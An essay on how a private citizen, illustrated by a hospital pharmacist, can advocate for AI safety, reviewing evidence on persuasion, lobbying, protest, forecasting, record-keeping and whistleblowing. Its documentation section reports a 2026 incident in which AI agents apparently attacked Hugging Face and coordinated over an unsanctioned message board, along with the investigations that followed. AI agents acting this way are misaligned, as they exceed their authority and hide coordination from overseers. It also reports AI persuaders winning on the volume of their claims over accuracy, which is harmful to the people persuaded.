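Most American adults already worry about AI, so the pharmacist's advocacy matters only if it turns someone's worry into action or reaches someone who can make a decision. She can talk to people she knows, contact her legislators, join a protest or campaign, write for a wide audience, or brief somebody with power. Whichever she chooses, four steps have to succeed in turn. She has to get a person's attention and change what that person thinks or does. The change then has to last until it matters, and someone in authority has to respond with a measure that makes AI safer. If each step had an even chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. The step most likely to fail depends on the route, so she needs to know where each route usually fails.

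### Talking to people she knows

Colleagues will give the pharmacist ten minutes that they would not give a stranger, so getting their attention is rarely the problem. It is also not especially hard to change what people think about AI for an hour or so. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, which is a small effect, but from very little reading.

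Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans more to read, using excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control, the fear that many advocates most want to convey. Another 718 participants read neutral articles, and it made little difference whether these described AI in human terms, so the pharmacist probably doesn't need to worry about using such language.

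*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of live argument. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, gave a talk at Harvard and then answered objections on stage from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. They polled the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the fifteen who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group and the speaker co-wrote the paper, so the size of the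 shift is weak evidence of the talk's effect. The difference between newcomers and experts is more believable. It suggests that an advocate would do better to talk to a colleague who has barely heard the argument than to one who has heard it many times.

Opinions changed by a single conversation tend to change back. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged thousands of typed conversations between strangers about British policy, then surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Human persuaders raised agreement with a policy by 7.3 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but at the follow-up the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

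Some conversations have longer effects. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in Miami in which canvassers spent about ten minutes at the door asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to think about transgender people in light of that experience. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. The pharmacist has an advantage over those canvassers because she can return to the subject whenever it comes up.

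Advocacy to people who already agree is more useful when it helps them act than when it tries to change their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had been unsympathetic, but gained signatures mainly among people who were already sympathetic. Of eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points.

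So the pharmacist would do better to spend lunch filling in a consultation response with a worried nurse than explaining takeoff speeds. If these conversations had the same effect as the chatbots, twenty of them would yield three or four extra responses. But the researchers paid their participants, and signing a petition takes almost no effort, so she should expect a smaller effect when she asks for anything harder.

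Colleagues who think AI will hurt somebody else may need to picture it happening to them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy failure. They tested it in one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on a cyberattack on satellites, with 894. In both, writing the story made the risk feel closer than an expert's story did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Support for action rose by about half a standard deviation for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding, so a risk can feel closer without much change in what people want done. Neither experiment was about AI, but the pharmacist can borrow the technique by asking a colleague what the staff on his ward would do on their third day without computers.

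### Reaching people who decide

There is surprisingly good evidence that phone calls can sway legislators. In *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive calls from constituents about a bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would support it by about 12 percentage points. This is the combined effect of a batch of calls. If twenty people had made them, each caller's share would be 0.6 of a percentage point, and few bills pass or fail by one vote.

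A state legislator who gets few calls is also close to the best case for a caller. Members of Congress get far more calls, and on AI they hear from the other side as well. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The most common reason a call fails is that there is no bill to support. A call matters most when a vote is coming and the legislator is undecided, which on AI has so far been more likely in a state capital than in Washington.

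Briefing an official in person could achieve more per hour than anything else on the list, but most people never get the meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016) studied a campaign group's requests for meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors as when it called them constituents.

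The pharmacist may know something officials don't, even though she isn't a donor. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. The pharmacist could offer similarly useful information by explaining how many hours her hospital could dispense drugs safely without its software. A state health official or the hospital's emergency planner might well make time to hear that. Neither needs her to repeat the general case for AI danger, which they can hear from better-known people.

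### Protests and campaigns

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues found that each additional protester at the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 led to well over one additional Republican vote. At these rallies, conservatives across the United States protested against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people at home in some places, and since the weather on one day has nothing to do with local politics, the researchers could compare similar places with larger and smaller rallies. Where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards, members of Congress voted more conservatively and Republicans won more votes in 2010.

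Applying that figure to AI would be a mistake. The Tea Party had wealthy backers, sympathetic television coverage and a party ready to adopt its demands. Its rallies also started local groups that kept working afterwards, so a protester who went straight home may have contributed little. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended Stop the AI Race, a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. A crowd of that size won't frighten a politician. But people can meet at a small rally, and a group that already exists can organise a far larger crowd after an accident, when a policy window may open.

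Someone who joins a campaign will probably spend her evenings knocking on doors or phoning voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Advertising a few months before the election looked promising, but the effect wore off by election day, according to Mother Jones's summary. Most voters already know which party they support, and a visit from a canvasser rarely changes that.

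Opinions about AI depend much less on party, so conversations about it may have more effect. That would probably change if one party adopted the cause and the other opposed it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is already large enough to make this a serious risk, so the pharmacist has reason to leave the president out of her argument.

Even in elections, careful targeting helped. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing group, ran early experiments to learn which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. A volunteer benefits from such testing only if she joins an organisation that does it.

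She will also share a reputation with the rest of the movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. A moderate group gained support when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protest reduces support for the movement that engages in it.

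Both results depend on people being able to tell the groups apart, which is doubtful for AI safety. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a twenty-year-old who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but a casual reader may remember only that it came from people who fear AI. Even if such an attack raised survey support for moderates by a few points, that would not justify hurting anyone.

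### Writing for a wide audience

People who read an opinion article tend to move towards its view. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave five newspaper opinion pieces to members of the public and to policy professionals. The readers shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and some of the shift lasted at least a month. But the pharmacist, unlike the researchers, has to find her own readers, and most articles by unknown writers get very few.

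The effects of advocacy are extremely uneven. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. He now campaigns against extinction risk and runs a nonprofit. One such reader may do more than thousands who read the article and do nothing, but Yudkowsky was writing in a famous magazine and had written on the subject for two decades. The pharmacist has a better chance of influencing readers if she writes for a pharmacists' journal about what to do when dispensing software fails. She knows more about this than most people who write about AI, and her readers could act on her advice the same week.

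### When machines argue better

The June experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that human persuasion will soon lose much of its value. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional charity canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The experiments offered prizes of up to £1,000.

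| Persuader | Immediate rise in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

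The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and persuasion correlated more strongly with the total number of claims than with the number of accurate ones. That should worry advocates who care about the truth, even when their own side is using the AI.

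If written arguments come to decide public questions, the side with the best AI systems will have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying those systems could choose which positions the systems will argue for. That would be a problem for people campaigning to restrain those companies. It also strengthens the case for trying to persuade people early, before AI tools fill public debate as Kokotajlo fears.

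Still, the experiments didn't test the things a colleague is good at. The researchers paid people to sit through the conversation, whereas campaigns have to win people's attention, and nobody in the experiments spoke face to face or with a friend. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up. Skill at arguing with strangers in writing has lost value, but the pharmacist may never have had it, and her colleagues' trust and her willingness to go with them to a meeting have not lost value in the same way.

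Using an AI to draft her messages could save her hours, but it may put off the people she most hopes to recruit, those who think AI is risky. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which covers the United States and Britain, found that the riskier people thought AI was, the more a campaign's use of AI for outreach made them want to avoid that campaign in future.

### Speaking plainly

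In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares says he thinks advocates do worse when they soften their message. He urges people, including those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe about AI, loudly and often. His main reason is that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude. The pharmacist's colleagues are more likely to take extinction seriously if she mentions it as she would a drug recall than if she adds an apologetic laugh, which teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He adds that she can cite the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who have said the danger is real, so she need not rely on her own authority.

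Kuran's account of hidden preferences gives another reason to state a fear in full, since a milder version may not encourage others who share it to speak up. Officials who hear only about small harms will also reasonably propose small remedies.

Some evidence supports Soares. Newcomers at his Harvard talk moved towards his view, and readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more concerned about catastrophe after reading about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) predicts the opposite reaction. It relies partly on terror management theory, which holds that people who think about their own death defend themselves by dismissing the message. The evidence for that theory is weaker than the paper suggests, since Klein and colleagues (2022) reported that a group of laboratories had failed to reproduce one of its standard results.

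Confusing plain speech with inflammatory speech can hurt an advocate. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. Soares advises people to say what they believe and no more, which would not have led Sherman to make those remarks. By the same advice, a speaker who thinks that extinction is unlikely but possible should say exactly that.

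### When the date passes

Advocates who say when they expect the transition risk losing credibility if the date is wrong. Suppose the pharmacist tells her ward that AI will transform their work by the end of 2027, but little has changed by January 2028. Her colleagues may then ignore her in 2029, when she might be right.

Researchers have studied this problem with US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. Presumably people who have taken shelter unnecessarily become slower to do it again. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate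 did not predict whether people took shelter. Most respondents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

The two results are hard to reconcile, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide to AI. A tornado warning comes from an official agency, and following it takes half an hour in a basement. A warning about AI may come from a colleague, and following it may mean rethinking a career, so people have more reason to resent it if it proves false. On the other hand, AI will probably keep doing remarkable things, and her colleagues may decide that she was early rather than wrong. They may also decide that AI is remarkable but harmless, which would make the next warning harder to give. Staying silent could also damage her credibility if something happens and people learn that she had expected it.

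She can give a probability instead of naming a firm date or staying silent. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, over many simulated nights, whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a forecasting aid that sometimes gave false alarms. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost, while making false alarms slightly rarer did not noticeably change how often they followed it. "I think there's a 30% chance by the end of 2028" may be more persuasive than a deadline, even though it sounds weaker, and she can honestly repeat it with a new number in 2029. She can also ask for things that will be useful even if she is wrong about the date, such as a paper backup for the dispensing system, which would help in an ordinary computer failure.

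### Extinction or jobs

Advocates disagree sharply about whether to recruit people by warning about extinction or by raising nearer concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, argue for nearer concerns. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

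This method can only rank messages against each other. A message that comes last may still move people, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Choosing a message on a screen is also different from acting on it, and the petition experiments show that a message can change opinions without producing action. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups point to a problem with the theme they favour. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

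The campaigners Transformer interviewed disagree more about what a movement would do once it had grown than about what the public cares about. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says that Congress will legislate on AI regardless and that organised constituencies will shape the result. If people who fear extinction stay outside a coalition about jobs, children and data centres, he expects lawmakers to leave their concerns out. Sherman fears extinction most but is willing to take "side roads" to address it. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that a coalition about everything will drop the issue of extinction as soon as it has to compromise. He also thinks a badly run popular movement could squander AI safety's two advantages, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

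In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about extinction remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This counts against the common criticism that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In one of the three experiments, the headlines may have made present harms seem less serious, but the next experiment did not repeat the result. None of the experiments tested whether people who join the pause movement because they worry about jobs come to care about extinction. Some in the movement thought they would, but changed their minds after appeals to artists angry about copyright brought in almost nobody.

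A hospital pharmacist can choose her message to fit the remedy she wants. If she is asking for a paper backup or independent testing of the prescribing system, patient safety is a true and sufficient reason, and these measures also help with larger failures. If she wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, fear of unemployment is a poor argument, because a generous retraining scheme would satisfy the people she recruited with it without reducing the danger she cares about.

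## Documentation for later use

If the pharmacist asks her hospital for a paper backup and the managers refuse, her dated, costed request still exists, and somebody may want it after the first serious outage. Documentation can be useful later even if nobody responds today, which makes it attractive to people who expect the public to react late. But it helps only if someone finds the record, trusts it and can still act on it. Others will probably never find a file on her own laptop, and a blog post that she has quietly edited doesn't deserve much trust.

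### Forecasts that someone can score

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts and their outcomes, shows that the wording of a forecast affects how easily it can be judged. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. The collection rates this "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, expected artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, defining it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as well as he could, and the collection rates his forecast false.

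Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. That didn't happen either, but another company's AI reportedly proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than a year after his deadline. A true-or-false score doesn't show how close a forecast came, so a forecaster should give probabilities for several dates.

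The pharmacist might write, "There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 my hospital will dispense at least half of its inpatient prescriptions without a pharmacist checking them, according to the department's monthly audit." The date, threshold and source are the forecast's resolution criteria, which will settle whether the event happened. She can then calculate her Brier score, the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. She can learn almost nothing about her judgment from one forecast, but if she makes twenty separate forecasts at 30%, about six should come true.

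She should also record her reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people may both expect human-level AI to come late, one because she expects slow progress on benchmarks and the other because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress. Fast progress on benchmarks should change the first person's mind much more than the second's.

*AI 2027* is the most ambitious forecast of this kind. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. The detail also made it possible to grade the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. They had predicted that one coding benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but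 the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Overall, they put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, which moves the start of takeoff from about 21 months after publication to 32 months, or late 2027.

The grading was candid, but it shows how much freedom authors have when they mark their own work. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. The original chart of how long a task AI could complete also contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the published chart, but 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the model behind it. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some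 older predictions, including the benchmark targets for mid-2025. Part of the apparent catching-up may therefore come from the change in what they graded. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the weights in advance and asking someone else to mark the predictions.

Their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. Other claims are even harder to check, and one reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo commented that nobody can grade the claim that an AI system is safely aligned until something goes wrong.

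Sceptics need records too. *My AI Predictions for 2027 (2025)* called the scenario far too fast and published a rival forecast, so that a claim at Christmas 2027 to have been right would count. It predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". After the events of 2026, people could argue for years about whether either phrase applies.

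*AI 2027* has changed its authors' forecasts and brought them attention, but there is little sign that it has changed policy. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025, a month after it appeared, that he had read it. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. An earlier forecast had already helped him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 post about the next five years turned out largely right, and OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. Very few forecasters do this well, and those who fail get less attention.

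### Evidence of what went wrong

On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering about the rubber seals in the booster rockets it made for the space shuttle. He warned that if a seal failed in one of the joints, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for a team to work on the problem. The company set up a task force, but he complained that it had too few people. In January 1986, he and his colleagues argued against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart on 28 January, killing all seven people on board.

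Boisjoly's memo led to an understaffed task force in 1985 but did not stop the launch. Its main effect came after the accident, when he gave it to the presidential commission investigating it. The company could then hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988. The commission also had the wreckage and other witnesses, so NASA would probably have redesigned the joint without him. But the memo was still useful evidence because it was specific, written before the accident, and sent to someone with authority over the problem.

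The commission also found that, before the launch, people had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals, and had seen no clear pattern. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. If the pharmacist records errors by the AI prescribing system, she should also record how many prescriptions it handled correctly and under what conditions, because an investigator can learn little from twelve errors without knowing whether they came from two hundred prescriptions or two million.

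The reports on the July attack on Hugging Face had a better chance of reaching people in time, because nobody had died and the companies were still building similar systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had done it, and that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and three outside investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published separate findings.

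For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outsiders Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how its agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The logs included details that might have been left out of a summary, such as one agent's refusal to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious.

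Wijk and his co-authors say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This helps, but readers still have to trust an inquiry whose subject controlled the access. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning (2026)* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, required by law if necessary. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters.

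The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what else METR wants for future inquiries: the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. That seems a sensible compromise, because a complete account two years later may come too late to inform most people's decisions.

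The August reports reached legislators quickly. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) announced that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, would speak to senators on 16 September. But the reports cannot have prompted all the bills that members of Congress introduced after the attack, because several came in July.

### Proposals waiting for a window

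The political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate "streams": officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change with elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three. It may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, because the people in power change, or because nobody has a workable proposal. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of an expiring law.

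The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the major economies adopted them twenty years later when the system of fixed rates collapsed.

Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some fifteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought before without success. Congress could act that quickly because much of the text already existed, but the speed left legislators little time to ask whether the powers suited the crisis.

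But people remember the proposals that governments adopted better than the many they didn't. After a gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook school in December 2012, senators had a bill on background checks for gun buyers, and polls showed overwhelming public support. It won 54 votes in April 2013 and needed 60. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 state bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model texts written by interest groups. More than 2,100 of these became law. Plenty of ordinary state bills pass too, so this is better evidence that legislators use ready-made text than that such text improves a bill's chances. Friedman seems right that preparation affects what a government can do quickly, but wrong if he meant that a crisis and a good draft are enough to get a policy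 adopted.

The AI legislation of 2026 fits this pattern so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in early June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors already had the text when the attack came, and they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

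Progress then slowed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the package had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. The draft package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Advocates who hope for a policy window can expect other people to have proposals ready for it too.

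In September, dire warnings from a researcher resigning from Anthropic jolted some lawmakers. Gold's sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027, and senators from both parties had already been working on it. November's elections may matter more. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took full control of six more states, and suggest that states may move faster than Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) expects openings for legislation but warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

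People worried about AI have missed an opportunity before. After ChatGPT brought a rush of attention to AI, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment? (2023)* asked why nobody had drawn up plans for it. One researcher replied that he had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people were convinced, and that he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen such a sudden change. Another had finished a paper for the general public and held it for months until GPT-4 came out. Others objected that such plans become outdated every couple of years, and that hindsight makes one future look obvious when people would have had to prepare for many.

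A usable proposal names the person who must act, gives the text that person would sign, and includes a cost and a starting date. The think tank IFP's recommendations on automated AI research partly meet this standard, since they assign tasks to Congress and to the government. One is for Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. Winning support for that became harder in November, when voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The pharmacist could write a two-page order for her hospital's medical director that sets out who prints the medication lists, how often and at what cost. If she reviews it every six months, she can send it within an hour of the next outage.

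The Franck Report of June 1945 was a careful proposal that came too late. Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. They proposed instead showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. But on 1 June the committee advising President Truman had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its scientific panel soon concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that Truman read the report.

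The report did not change anything about the bombings, and it stayed secret until 1946. Its forecast held up well. The scientists had thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some of the scientists also joined the campaign that put American atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. The report may have helped that campaign, but it is hard to separate its influence from theirs.

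### Disclosing wrongdoing

Someone who discloses an employer's wrongdoing risks far more than a forecaster does, and the law may not protect her. The main whistleblower laws treat AI differently in California, at the US federal level and in the European Union.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Who gets protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Staff of the largest AI developers who assess or manage serious safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law |
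| United States (federal) | Bill pending in November | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security failures, breaches of federal law, and serious dangers the company has failed to address |
| European Union | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |

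California's law has a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. California also has an older law for employees who report suspected violations of any law.

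The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of lawbreaking, while many of the gravest AI risks come from conduct that is still legal. The bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Senate, 2025) would close much of this gap. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. In June he had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Kaine* (Defense Daily) describes that amendment as still unresolved.

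Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, find gaps even in these proposals. The bills would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still make employees sign one, and many people stay silent because they don't know it can't be enforced. Unpaid outside testers would get no protection. It is also unclear whether a company could take back an employee's shares, as OpenAI threatened to do in 2024 when Kokotajlo refused to promise never to criticise it.

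European law protects more people than American law, but its protection also depends on a breach of the law. This condition is less limiting than in America because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. Someone who goes to the press first is usually protected only if, for example, the public is in imminent danger or a cover-up is likely.

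None of these AI provisions was written for a hospital pharmacist in the United States. Many states have separate laws for health workers who report unsafe care. She should read her own state's law, or ask a lawyer about it, before she needs it.

### What to leave out

Confidentiality limits what a health worker can keep as well as what she can publish. American privacy rules let her give patient information to a regulator or her own lawyer if she believes in good faith that the hospital is endangering patients. They don't let her give it to a journalist or keep a private archive at home. She can usually note the date, the type of error and the number of the official incident report without recording any patient's name. An employee of an AI company faces a similar problem with trade secrets, and copying files before leaving can lead to a lawsuit for theft even if the disclosure is strong.

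Some information is dangerous to publish, whoever owns it. A full account of how an AI system broke into a hospital network would help both investigators and the next attacker. Security researchers usually tell the affected company first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Someone documenting an AI failure can do the same by sending the details to the manufacturer and the regulator, and publishing only that the failure occurred, when it did and what harm it caused.

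She can also prove that a private record existed on a given date without revealing what is in it. A program called a hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. If she publishes the string today and releases the file in 2029, anyone can run the program and check that the two match. If the file is very short, a stranger could guess its contents by testing likely sentences, so she should add a line of random characters. The method proves that she hasn't altered the file, but not that its contents are true. It also doesn't show that she revealed every forecast she made, so someone could register ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

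### If nobody has time to read it

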